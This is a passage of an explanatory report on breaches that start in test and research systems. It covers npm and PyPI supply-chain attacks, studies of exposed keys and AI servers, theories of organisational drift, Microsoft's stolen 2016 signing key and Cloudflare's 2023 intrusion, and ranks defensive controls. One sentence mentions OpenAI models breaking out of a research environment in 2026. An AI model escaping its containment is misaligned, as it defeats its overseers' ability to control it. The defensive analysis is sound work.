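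OpenAI might have avoided this second incident. After the Axios attack, it had begun setting its computers to refuse very new packages, which gives others time to spot malware first, but the two infected computers did not have the setting yet. Even a one-day delay would probably have been enough, because an outside researcher noticed the TanStack attack within 26 minutes. The maintainers marked the packages as unsafe within the hour and npm removed them that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

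Removing the packages did not protect companies whose credentials the malware had already taken. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced the credentials it thought the malware had exposed on 11 May but missed one. Three days later, an intruder used that credential to start copying all the company's code repositories, and then demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company refused to pay. Within four hours of confirming the breach, the company suspended every application connected to its GitHub account, where it keeps its code. The intruder obtained some business contacts' names and email addresses along with the code, but did not reach customers' production systems.

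### LiteLLM: the same package twice

Many AI developers use LiteLLM, an open-source tool, to connect their programs to models from different companies, so a computer that runs it is likely to hold keys to AI services. In March 2026, attackers got LiteLLM's publishing key for PyPI through Trivy, a security scanner they had also compromised. They used the key to publish versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

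Users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them, about two and a half hours after the first upload. Thirteen users had reported the problem. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest, which explains why so many people downloaded the malware so quickly. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the attack might have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. The number of organisations that intruders went on to enter may be much smaller.

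After the March attack, LiteLLM separated its tests, security scans and publishing from one another and began moving to short-lived publishing keys, according to its *Security Update* (2026) and later notes. These sensible changes made the attack harder to repeat, but in October an attacker found another way in.

In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker used the key in October to enter the tool and found a token there that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker then published another version that stole credentials. The release passed review because the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit it and to approve it,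 according to Arghire (2026) in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.

This version was on PyPI for only about two hours, but users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. As of late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed this version on a computer with internet access to replace every password and key that the computer could access.

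## How often are test and research systems left exposed?

Nobody knows what share of breaches begin in a test system. Breach notices list the data lost, and official tallies count the people affected, but they seldom record whether the intruder first entered a production system. That detail comes out late, if at all. The ICO, for example, published its account of the LastPass breach three years after the event. The published cases also lean towards large companies, since a small firm that finds an intruder's program on its test server will probably delete the server and tell nobody.

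Researchers have counted what is visible from outside, such as access keys in web pages and servers that accept requests from anyone, or have asked companies. Most of these counts measure exposure, meaning that an outsider could have got in, and only a few include evidence that someone did.

### Keys in web pages and public code

Hemanth Gorijala, an independent security researcher, had permission to examine about 2,000 web applications at one organisation. They were the applications covered by the engagement and were not chosen for looking risky. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) reports that 113 of them (5.65 per cent) sent at least one live credential to visitors' browsers.

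Most of these keys probably never appeared in the programmers' source code. A modern web application sends the browser a file of JavaScript, and the build system that creates this file can copy keys into it from its own settings. The repository holds only a placeholder, so scanning it doesn't reveal the keys. In 63 of the 113 applications, a single file contained everything needed to log in to Microsoft's identity service as the application itself. Gorijala tried this with two applications. One gave access to the personal data of thousands of users, and the other would probably have let a visitor reset other people's passwords.

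The same build process produces the test copies of an application. Gorijala found identical credentials in the production, pre-production and test copies of the same application "in multiple cases", but does not say how many. An intruder could therefore take a production key from a test copy that held no real data, as with the lamp shop's reused storage token. Cancelling the key would disable it in every copy, but if the build system puts the replacement in the same file, the next build will expose that one too.

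The 5.65 per cent figure comes from one organisation, where most of the affected applications used the same programming framework and shared a build process, so one bad template could have caused many of the 113 cases. Gorijala gives a margin of error of 4.7 to 6.8 per cent, calculated as if the applications were independent, and warns against applying the figure to other companies. The figure is also for production applications, as the study has no separate count of test copies.

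Some of the leaked keys were minor. The most common kind, found in 62 applications, lets a program send monitoring data to Microsoft, and those applications shared only 15 keys. The detection method does not test keys with the companies that issued them, so whether a key is "live" seems to be partly an analyst's judgement.

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the front pages of about ten million websites for credentials to 14 services, including Amazon's cloud, GitHub and OpenAI, and tested whether they worked. The search software flagged about two million candidates, but only 1,748 worked. Nearly all the rejected ones were strings that happened to look like GitHub keys. The working keys appeared on 9,804 sites, or fewer than one in a thousand, and stayed there for 12 months on average. One outside company's script had spread a single key across many of these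 sites, so the site count overstates the number of separate leaks.

The two studies' rates differ by a factor of more than fifty. Gorijala looked deeper into each application and counted kinds of key that outsiders cannot easily verify, and many of the ten million websites are probably simple ones with no such keys to leak. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean that Gorijala's organisation was fifty times as careless.

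Automated scans also miss many credentials. Gorijala compiled a list of 194 credentials from the 113 applications and ran nine scanners on the same files. The best conventional scanner found 37 per cent. Another scanner, which Gorijala develops, found 78 per cent. All nine missed the same 27 credentials.

The largest recent count is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which reports 28,649,024 new secrets in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. The number rose mainly because developers published more code. They made 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, about 43 per cent more than in 2024, so the rate fell from about 16 secrets per thousand commits to roughly 15. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, announced the report by saying that leaks are growing faster than the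 software ecosystem. That is true relative to the number of developers since 2021, but not relative to commits in 2025.

Keys to AI services are an exception, because leaks of them grew much faster than commits. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 of these leaked keys, up 81 per cent. The totals don't show how many of the keys opened a test system, or how many anyone used.

### Training applications on the open internet

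Security teams practise on web applications that are deliberately full of flaws. These applications should run on a closed network, but some companies put them on the internet for a course or a sales demonstration and forget about them. They are an extreme kind of test system, and one of the few kinds that a scanner can recognise from outside.

Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) describes a search for ten such applications using Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The search returned more than 10,000 results. Removing duplicates, dead links and decoys left 1,926 working applications on 1,626 servers. Of those servers, 974 ran on the three largest cloud services, and the researcher broke into machines in this group to see what could be reached from them. The researcher obtained 109 sets of cloud credentials, about one for every nine servers,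 and many had far more permissions than a training exercise needs.

Pentera sells security testing, so it gains from alarming results, but three of the companies it names confirmed the exposures and fixed them. At Cloudflare, a training application gave read access to hundreds of storage areas, though the researcher did not open any. At Palo Alto Networks, another gave full control of a cloud account, which the company said was an isolated training account with no sensitive data. If so, an intruder would have gained little beyond free computing.

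Pentera also found signs of earlier intruders. One of the ten applications, DVWA, accounted for 616 of the installations, and about 20 per cent of those contained malicious software planted by outsiders, such as programs that mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. More than half of the 616 still accepted the default password, "password". DVWA is easier to break into than an ordinary test server, so the share of test systems in general that contain such software is probably lower.

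Pentera's figures may be older than the date of its article implies, because E.V.Information Security's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2025) appeared five months earlier with the same title and much the same text. Pentera also could not count the training applications that companies had kept off the internet, so it cannot say what share of all training applications were exposed.

Pentera discarded most of its raw results. Counts made without that step are suspect because *honeypots*, decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders, look like exposed servers to a scanner. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) compares four earlier scans for medical imaging servers. Three had no filter for decoys and other noise, and the fourth did not disclose one. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested servers that connect AI models to outside tools, warns that using hand-picked samples or code repositories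 instead of scans gives a biased picture of what is online.

### What companies say about themselves

Surveys can cover systems that no scanner can reach. Perforce's *High Confidence, Persistent Risk* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of the business leaders surveyed said their organisation had suffered a breach or theft involving sensitive data in non-production environments. Perforce, which ran the survey with the market research firm Hanover Research, sells Delphix, a product that disguises real data before developers and testers use it.

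A year earlier, Perforce's *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2025) put the figure at 60 per cent of 280 leaders, up from 54 per cent in 2024. The question asks whether an organisation has experienced such a breach, with no time limit, so the share answering yes should rarely fall among the same companies, let alone from 60 to 34 per cent in a year. The change must come largely from who answered or how they understood the question. Perforce deserves some credit for publishing the lower number.

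The respondents also came disproportionately from very large organisations. According to Perforce's *Respondents Snapshot* (2026), 54 per cent of the 518 worked at organisations with at least 25,000 employees. Perforce's definition of non-production includes business analysis and AI training as well as development and testing, so some of the reported breaches may not have involved a test system.

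The surveys are better evidence that companies keep real data in test systems. In 2025, 95 per cent of respondents said they used sensitive data in software testing, although Perforce deliberately surveyed people whose organisations handle sensitive consumer data. In 2026, 99 per cent had a policy of disguising data outside production, and 84 per cent allowed exceptions. The 84 per cent figure overstates the problem, because the most common "exception", chosen by 48 per cent, was using as little data as possible. Only 29 per cent said they allowed exceptions when the business accepted the risk.

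### AI clusters, model servers and research data

The clearest evidence of abuse at scale involves Ray, a free program that spreads AI computing jobs across many machines. Its developers intended it for closed networks, so anyone who can reach its control page can run commands on the cluster without a password. The developers regard this as a design choice and tell users to keep Ray off the internet. Security databases list the open access as a flaw, but no specific update fixes it.

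In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders were using open Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in November 2025 and watched as it happened. The attackers ran their own jobs on the victims' machines and used Ray's scheduler to reach every computer in a cluster, much as Guo and colleagues had warned.

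It is much less clear how many clusters the attackers entered. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, but elsewhere in the same article they put the number at over 200,000. They describe the growth since 2024 as tenfold, but they also give the earlier figure as a few thousand, which would make the growth far more than tenfold. They add that some of the servers were honeypots and that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, but they don't say how many. The 230,000 figure is therefore not a count of hacked research clusters. Oligo's evidence supports the weaker claim that intruders repeatedly found and used open AI clusters, some of them at startups and research labs.

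A better study of a similar program, Ollama, shows how much such totals depend on the method. Ollama lets people run language models on their own machines and has no built-in password check. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year, ending in February 2026. They found 13,254 addresses on an average day and 152,137 over the whole year. An earlier industry report had given 175,000. More than a quarter of the year's addresses appeared on only one day, and a single machine can appear under several addresses if its cloud provider changes them.

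Both of Xu and colleagues' figures are correct, but the daily one better shows how many servers an intruder could find at any moment. It rose by 53 per cent between the first day and the last. The researchers recorded only which models and software versions the servers offered, so they cannot say how many had been abused. Not every Ollama server is a research system, since people also run Ollama on laptops and for finished products.

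Incidents at individual AI organisations are easier to interpret. In September 2023 the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers, while sharing models on GitHub, had published a link that gave access to 38 terabytes of internal storage, including backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft cancelled the link and said that no customer data had been exposed. In January 2025 Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. Because the chats came from real users, the database may not have been a test system. In both cases, Wiz showed that the data was open but not that an intruder had taken it.

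The third incident went further because the affected company itself reported an intrusion. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced in May 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running demonstration programs. It suspected that someone had obtained some of the secrets that users stored there, and it cancelled some access tokens. It did not say how many secrets the intruder had read.

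### What can be said about frequency

These counts support the claim that thousands of training applications and AI servers are open to strangers at any given time, and that intruders find and use some of them. They also make it likely that many large companies keep real customer data in test systems. Both claims would hold even if the totals were off by a factor of several.

These studies don't show what share of breaches start outside production, or how likely a particular company's test server is to be broken into this year. They also don't show that test systems are exposed more often than production systems, because none of them compared the two. A researcher making that comparison would need a full list of both kinds of system at many companies, and would have to track them long enough to see which ones intruders entered. AI labs can study their own experiments more easily because they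 can search the records of past evaluation runs, as Anthropic has done.

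## Why do organisations leave these systems weak?

Many of the weaknesses in these breaches were simple to fix, and some companies already knew about them. Patreon had five days' warning about its exposed debugging tool. LiteLLM's staff knew they had published a master key five months before an attacker used it.

The lamp shop's staging server could have stayed weak for any of five reasons. The programmers may have protected it lightly because it was "only a test". The person who set it up may have left without handing it over. Someone may have opened it to the internet for one afternoon and never closed it. The list of machines to update and monitor may have covered only the live shop. Or the programmers may have had warnings about the server for two years, seen no harm follow, and stopped reading them.

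The remedy depends on the reason. An inventory would help a company find servers that nobody owns, but it would do little for a company whose staff already know about the servers and have stopped worrying about them.

### How organisations drift into danger

The main theories of how organisations begin to tolerate danger come from studies of accidents. The best known is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought the disaster was a typical case of misconduct. She changed her mind after records in the National Archives showed that NASA's managers had followed their own procedures.

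Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes what she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters. When boosters came back with damaged O-rings, the engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, because they believed a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. They used that decision as a precedent for the next flight, and over several years accepted more and more damage.

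The warnings before the Challenger disaster were hard to interpret. After a flight with O-ring damage, there might be several with none. The worst damage before 1986 followed three very cold nights, and the engineers did not expect such cold again. By mid-1985 the O-rings were eroding on every flight, but the engineers found this reassuring because they had predicted it.

If Vaughan's theory applies to a test server, the staff know about its weakness and have approved it. A scan shows that the server is exposed, somebody finds no sign of harm, and the company formally accepts the risk for another year, with all the paperwork in order. NASA at least got new measurements from every flight, but a company learns very little from a year with no known breach, since perhaps nobody attacked the server, or somebody did and went unnoticed. The theory also doesn't explain forgotten servers, because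 nobody is seeing the warnings and getting used to them.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, put more weight on the everyday pressure to save money and effort. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes three limits on work. Past the first the company fails financially, past the second the workload is too heavy, and past the third an accident may happen. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, so working practices tend to move towards the third limit.

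One of his examples is the ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries were routinely overweight, the ferry carried too many passengers, and managers were pressing the crew to hurry. The people making these decisions worked in different places, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

Rasmussen also explains why layers of protection decay. When one of several defences fails, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody notices the failure. One of the lamp shop's programmers may have left the order database open to the internal network, and another may have put the staging server on the internet, assuming that the database had a password. Neither would see any harm until an intruder used both gaps. Cook (1998) argues more generally in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a catastrophe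 needs several small failures, none sufficient alone.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced this drift in a computer simulation. This is evidence that the theory is coherent, but not that real companies behave this way.

The third theory is Scott Snook's idea of practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People adapt the rules to their own work, usually without harm. Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, uses the idea in *Friendly Fire* to help explain an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq by mistake, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation found no culprit. According to ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a serious accident is most likely when people used to adapting the rules enter a tightly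 coupled situation, in which one group's actions quickly affect another's.

Developers working on a test system easily get into the habit of sharing a password, skipping updates and copying data as they need it. This does little harm while the system is isolated, but it becomes dangerous when a colleague connects the system to production for a realistic rehearsal, assuming that the developers have followed the written rules.

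These were all accidents, with no opponent searching for the gaps. Because intruders do look for them, a company has less time to notice that its practices have drifted.

### Microsoft's 2016 key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest official study of a company's security culture. It covers an attack on Microsoft that came earlier in 2023 than the one on its old test tenant. The board, which was a US government body with members from government and industry, interviewed 20 organisations for the review. In May and June 2023, a group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

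The group got in with a stolen signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity service issues a *token*, or digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge tokens and open other people's mailboxes.

Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it should not have opened the mailboxes of companies or governments. But the email system's developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of key had signed a token, so the intruders could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online.

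Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It already replaced the keys for business accounts automatically and meant to do the same for consumer keys, but until then its staff replaced those by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert for old keys, and the 2016 key still worked in June 2023.

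The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and listed the errors behind it. The stolen key would have been useless if Microsoft had resumed changing its keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up an alert for old keys. Without the flaw in the email system, the key would not have opened government mailboxes. Microsoft also did not check for tokens it had not issued, and it learned of the attack from the State Department. Other large cloud providers had strengthened their systems after a 2009 hacking campaign that Google has linked to the same group. Google, for example, began recording the tokens it issued, where possible, so that it could recognise forgeries.

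The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable, but thought that together they showed a company that gave security too little priority. It also treated the later breach through the test tenant as evidence against Microsoft, although it had not investigated that breach.

This verdict is more convincing than those of most post-mortems because other providers facing the same threat had made different choices. But the board inferred the culture mainly from decisions and their results. It does not describe what the people who stopped the key changes knew at the time, or how much risk they thought they were taking.

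For a while, the theft of the key looked like another breach through a non-production system. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced it to a crash of the signing system in April 2021. The crash produced a *crash dump*, a snapshot of the program's memory, which included the key because of a timing error. Staff then moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to a debugging environment, where engineers look for the causes of faults. An intruder who had taken over an engineer's account had access to that environment and probably found the key there.

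But Microsoft never found a crash dump that contained the key. In November 2023, it told the board it had realised soon after publication that its explanation was inaccurate. It did not correct the page until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis in the correction was still that the key had left the secure environment through operational errors and that the intruders had found it in a debugging environment. By the end of the board's review, the company had considered 46 possible explanations but still did not know how or when the intruders got the key, and nobody has established that the theft began outside production.

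The correction does show that the route was possible. In 2021 Microsoft did not forbid staff from moving crash dumps out of the secure environment, but it does now.

### How well do the five explanations hold up?

The 2016 key is good evidence that temporary exceptions become permanent. Microsoft stopped changing keys because of an outage and had not resumed two years later. The old test application with rights over staff email may be another example, if someone approved those rights for a test. But the signing system was part of production, so temporary exceptions become permanent there too. This explanation accounts better for weak systems in general than for any difference between test and production.

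It is also fairly clear that companies protect production first. Microsoft says its production environment has background checks, special workstations and a ban on email and web browsing. It allowed both on the corporate network, which included the debugging environment. However, the Cyber Safety Review Board found serious gaps in production monitoring too, such as the missing alert for old keys.

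Poor monitoring also makes it harder to discover where a breach began. Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to determine whether an intruder had taken the key from the debugging environment.

There is less evidence about systems whose owners have left. Microsoft's old test tenant looks like one, but Microsoft has not said who was responsible for it. The board's nearest example involves Affirmed Networks, a mobile-network company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave an Affirmed engineer an account on its corporate network. It believes that intruders had already compromised the engineer's laptop, and in 2021 they used it to enter the network. The laptop had an owner throughout, so the case shows only that a company can acquire a system without checking it properly.

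Vaughan's study is strong evidence that people can learn to discount warnings, but the State Department's experience shows that they don't always. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, called Big Yellow Taxi. It had given false alarms before, and the activity that set it off in June 2023 could have been normal. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. It probably helped that they had designed the alert themselves and that responding to it was their job. An alert at OpenAI in June 2026, the month before its models broke out of a research environment, is a more direct test for AI labs.

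The explanation with the least support is that the word "test" itself makes people careless. None of the studies described so far tested this by comparing two systems with the same data and connections but different labels. The nearest parallel is NASA's decision to declare the shuttle "operational" after its fourth flight, meaning that the test period was over. Vaughan writes that developmental testing then became impossible, although the technology was still experimental. But NASA also had a launch schedule to keep, so it is hard to say how much the word mattered. The effect of the label is also hard to isolate in test systems, because they usually have smaller budgets and fewer staff than production systems.

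### When is a weak test system a reasonable choice?

Guarding every system equally would be wasteful. Suppose securing the lamp shop's staging server would cost £500 a year and prevent a break-in that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. If a break-in would cost £1,000, securing the server would avoid an average loss of £20 a year, and the programmers should spend their time on something else. If the server holds the customer table and a break-in would cost £100,000, the average loss is £2,000 a year, and they should secure it. Avoiding waste is therefore a good reason to leave a server weak only if the company has checked what is on it, which it can't do if it has forgotten the server exists.

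*A very temporary operating instruction*, a study of air traffic control, notes that people may bend rules to keep a system safe as conditions change, although this can also make it less safe. Rasmussen points out that people at work almost never follow written rules exactly, so after an accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke one. Companies that have never had a breach may take just as many shortcuts, so an investigator who studies only breached companies can't tell whether shortcuts explain why those companies were breached and others weren't.

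Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers argued against launching in the cold, but their charts also showed O-ring problems on the warmest flight, and they had used some of the same data to recommend earlier launches. Similarly, a company with 500 exposed test servers may have 500 warnings, and after a breach people will ask why it ignored the one about the server that was attacked.

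Blaming complacency can also divert attention from the people who set budgets. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, which required more launches than NASA's resources allowed. Vaughan criticises the Challenger investigation for focusing on middle managers and omitting the leaders who had made that bargain. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and according to Columbia Magazine the official report echoed the findings on Challenger.

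The Cyber Safety Review Board partly avoided this mistake. It addressed its advice to Microsoft's chief executive and directors, and suggested that they consider delaying new features until security had improved. It also said that cloud companies should stop charging extra for detailed security logs. The State Department had paid for the logs that its alert relied on, but the Commerce Department had not. Because Microsoft had never collected those logs for the Commerce Department, more careful staff there could not have looked back at what the intruders had done in its mailboxes.

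To distinguish neglect from a reasonable risk that turned out badly, an investigator would need a record made before the breach. It should list the system's owner, data, credentials, connections and known weaknesses. It should also include the expected cost of a fix, who accepted the risk and when they would review it.

A single record of this kind would not be enough. NASA had such records too, along with a written process for accepting risk, and its engineers assessed the boosters before every flight. Each decision looked reasonable by itself, and the growing tolerance for damage was visible only across the whole series. An investigator would need to see how the company's decisions about a system changed over time. Records for similar systems that nobody broke into would also show whether the company usually ended its exceptions on time.

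Microsoft's decision to stop changing keys in 2021 may have been a reasonable risk, since the manual process had just been involved in a major outage. Leaving the 2016 key in use for two more years without an alert is much harder to defend, because the company already had a system that changed keys automatically for business accounts. A dated, reasoned decision to extend the pause might change that judgement, but the board's review does not mention one.

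## Which controls stopped or limited such breaches?

Most advice on protecting test systems relies on judgements about what could have stopped or limited a breach, such as the Cyber Safety Review Board's view that Microsoft could have made the stolen 2016 key useless in several ways. Records of a control actually limiting a breach are much rarer. Cloudflare published one after a 2023 intrusion, when access rules and separated networks kept the intruder away from its main systems. HealthCare.gov is another example, because the test server that a hacker entered in 2014 reportedly held no personal data.

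The best evidence that a control works is a record of an intruder trying and failing to get past it. An investigation that blames a breach on a missing control provides weaker evidence, since the intruder might have found another way in. A measure that a company promises after a breach mainly shows what the company thinks went wrong. A rule in a security standard is weaker evidence still, because it reflects what experts consider sensible, and a company that follows it can still be breached.

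Companies seldom publish failed break-ins, so a control without a recorded success may still work perfectly well.

### Cloudflare: four credentials that still worked

Cloudflare runs a network that speeds up and protects other companies' websites. In October 2023, an intruder at Okta, which handles logins for Cloudflare, obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. TechTarget reports that Cloudflare announced on 20 October that it had contained the attack. But *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, a later account by three Cloudflare executives, says that the company had failed to replace four of the thousands of stolen credentials. All four belonged to programs rather than people, and staff wrongly believed they were unused.

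An intruder began trying these credentials on 14 November. Cloudflare's login system and its customer control panel rejected them. One credential gave access to a cloud environment behind Cloudflare's app marketplace, but that environment had no access to the global network or customer data. Two others gave access to the company's internal wiki and its bug database.

The intruder seemed to be looking for a way into the global network. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and on 22 November they installed remote-control software on the server that ran the wiki and the bug database. Over the next day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and downloaded 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the intruder had then copied the code elsewhere, so it treated the code as stolen.

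The intruder used the same server to try to enter a console server, which is used to manage other equipment, in a São Paulo data centre not yet in production. The attempt failed, even though Cloudflare had not enforced one of the access rules that should have blocked it. The company's logs also recorded failed attempts on its build system, release system and network configuration.

Cloudflare's logs are better evidence than Stack Overflow had, because they show that the intruder tried to get past the barriers. However, Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys together and do not say which of them stopped the attempt in São Paulo, so the case supports the combination but does not show which control mattered most.

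The Cloudflare intruder also entered through a production system rather than a test environment, but the case is still relevant because the intruder ran into barriers between systems, including one around an unfinished data centre. Cloudflare has an interest in making those barriers look good, but the security company CrowdStrike examined the intrusion separately and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

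The barriers gave Cloudflare the nine days it needed to notice the intruder. On 23 November, the intruder added one of the stolen accounts to a group of administrators. An automatic alert followed two minutes later, and staff disabled the account 35 minutes after that.

Cloudflare then put a large part of its technical staff on a security project that lasted until 5 January. They replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, physically separated test and staging systems, and reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network. The company also sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers and replaced it, although they found nothing wrong. Replacing the last four credentials in October would have taken much less work.

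### HealthCare.gov: a test server with nothing to steal

In July 2014 a hacker uploaded malicious software to a server used to test code for HealthCare.gov, the US government website where Americans buy health insurance. According to The Week's *Hackers breached HealthCare.gov server, apparently left empty-handed*, a government spokesman said that the server should not have been connected to the internet, had no security software and still had the manufacturer's default password. MPR News' *Hacker breached HealthCare.gov* (2014) reports that staff noticed the intrusion on 25 August, so it went undetected for at least three weeks.

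The hacker apparently took nothing. The health department said that "the server did not contain consumer personal information" and that no data had left the agency, according to Fortune's *Hackers hit the federal healthcare exchange* (2014). Government investigators found only one affected server.

Patreon's debug server was just as exposed, but it held real user data, which became public. The comparison suggests that keeping real data off a test server can limit the damage even when every control meant to keep intruders out has failed. This protection doesn't depend on the intruder's goals or skill.

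The HealthCare.gov breach was a fairly easy test, though, because the hacker probably wanted a machine to attack other websites with, rather than medical or financial records. SC Magazine's *CMS says no consumer data exposed in HealthCare.gov test server hack* reports that the software was designed for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it unavailable. Someone looking for records might have tried to move from the test server to others. Officials did not say whether that would have worked, or whether the server lacked personal data because of a rule or by luck.

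### How the main controls work

The lamp shop's staging server lasted two years because nobody had to decide to keep it. With an expiry date, it would switch off after, say, 30 days unless its named owner renewed it. The owner would also have to transfer it to someone else before leaving the company. The shop can put expiry dates on permissions too, such as the approval that lets a test program read staff email.

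Cloudflare's mistake suggests that staff should likewise cancel any credential that nobody seems to use. If a program still needs it, that program will stop working, and the staff will learn what was using the credential.

When staging and production use separate identities, an attacker can't use a key stolen from one to enter the other. Besides giving staging its own token, the lamp shop can give each programmer one account for staging and another for production. This works only if the two accounts are not linked the way the LastPass engineer's work and personal accounts were.

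Multifactor authentication has to cover test accounts too, because an intruder will look for an account without it. Multifactor authentication doesn't protect the credentials that programs use, so Cloudflare's intruder could use four such credentials even though the company's staff logged in with physical security keys.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful. A program requests a new key when it starts, instead of keeping a permanent one in a settings file, and the key expires after perhaps an hour. Cloudflare's intruder used credentials stolen about four weeks earlier, and hour-long keys would have expired by then. Short-lived keys are less useful against an intruder who is still inside, like the attackers who took TanStack's publishing key while it was valid.

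The lamp shop can keep customer data out of tests by inventing customers or masking real ones. Masking replaces names, addresses and other identifying details in real records. It preserves the odd cases that tend to break software, such as a customer with 400 orders, but somebody may still recognise a person from what is left. Invented data avoids this problem, but programmers have to think of the odd cases themselves.

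Companies that segment their networks most easily miss the machines that need to reach both sides, such as backup servers and administrators' tools. An intruder who controls one of these machines can use it to get around the firewall.

The lamp shop can also deny the staging server outbound access by default, except to a short list of addresses such as the payment company's test service. NIST recommends the general principle "deny unless explicitly authorized", explaining that in a large system, the conditions for allowing something are often shorter and more complete than a list of everything to block.

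Cloudflare's response shows why blocking known bad addresses is weaker than allowing only approved ones. Cloudflare blocked the intruder's known addresses on the evening of 23 November, more than a day after the intruder installed the remote-control software. If the server had been able to contact only approved addresses, the software would probably have been useless from the start. HealthCare.gov's test server could not have attacked other websites if it had had no outbound access.

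A decoy credential is a key that looks real but opens nothing, and it raises an alarm when someone tries it. The lamp shop could leave one in the staging server's settings file. No legitimate program or person has a reason to use it, so there should be few false alarms. Cloudflare's intruder was searching the wiki for secrets about a week before an alert exposed the intrusion, and a decoy there might have revealed it sooner. But a decoy does not block anything, and a careful intruder may recognise it or never try it.

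The table ranks these controls by the best evidence from the cases so far.

| Control | Best evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation and access rules | An intruder tried to get past them and failed | Cloudflare, 2023 |
| No real data in tests | An intruder entered and there was no personal data to take | HealthCare.gov, 2014 |
| Short-lived or promptly replaced credentials | An investigation blamed their absence | Microsoft's 2016 key; Cloudflare's four credentials |
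| Separate identities | A regulator blamed their absence | LastPass, 2022 |
| Multifactor authentication on test accounts | The company required it afterwards | Microsoft, 2023–24 |
| Expiry dates and owners | The company removed unused systems afterwards | Microsoft, 2023–24 |
| Outbound access denied by default | Experts recommend the principle | NIST |
| Decoy credentials | None of these companies reported catching an intruder with one | |

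The lower rows are not necessarily worse controls, because nobody can observe a break-in that didn't happen.

### Microsoft's clean-up

Microsoft has published by far the largest figures on removing forgotten systems. By September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, according to Techzine. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report from April, put the total at 6.3 million tenants. In November 2025, Microsoft reported retiring another 560,000 tenants and 83,000 applications. If all those tenants were retired after April, the total would be nearly 6.9 million. The latest report, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), from July, reports that 1.4 million unused applications have been removed but gives no new figure for tenants.

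These figures measure how much work was done but not how many breaches it prevented. Removing unused tenants is clearly worthwhile, because an intruder cannot enter a tenant that no longer exists. But most of the removed tenants were probably harmless, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one tenant and one application. Even if Microsoft missed only one in ten thousand of its unused tenants, about 630 would remain after it removed 6.3 million.

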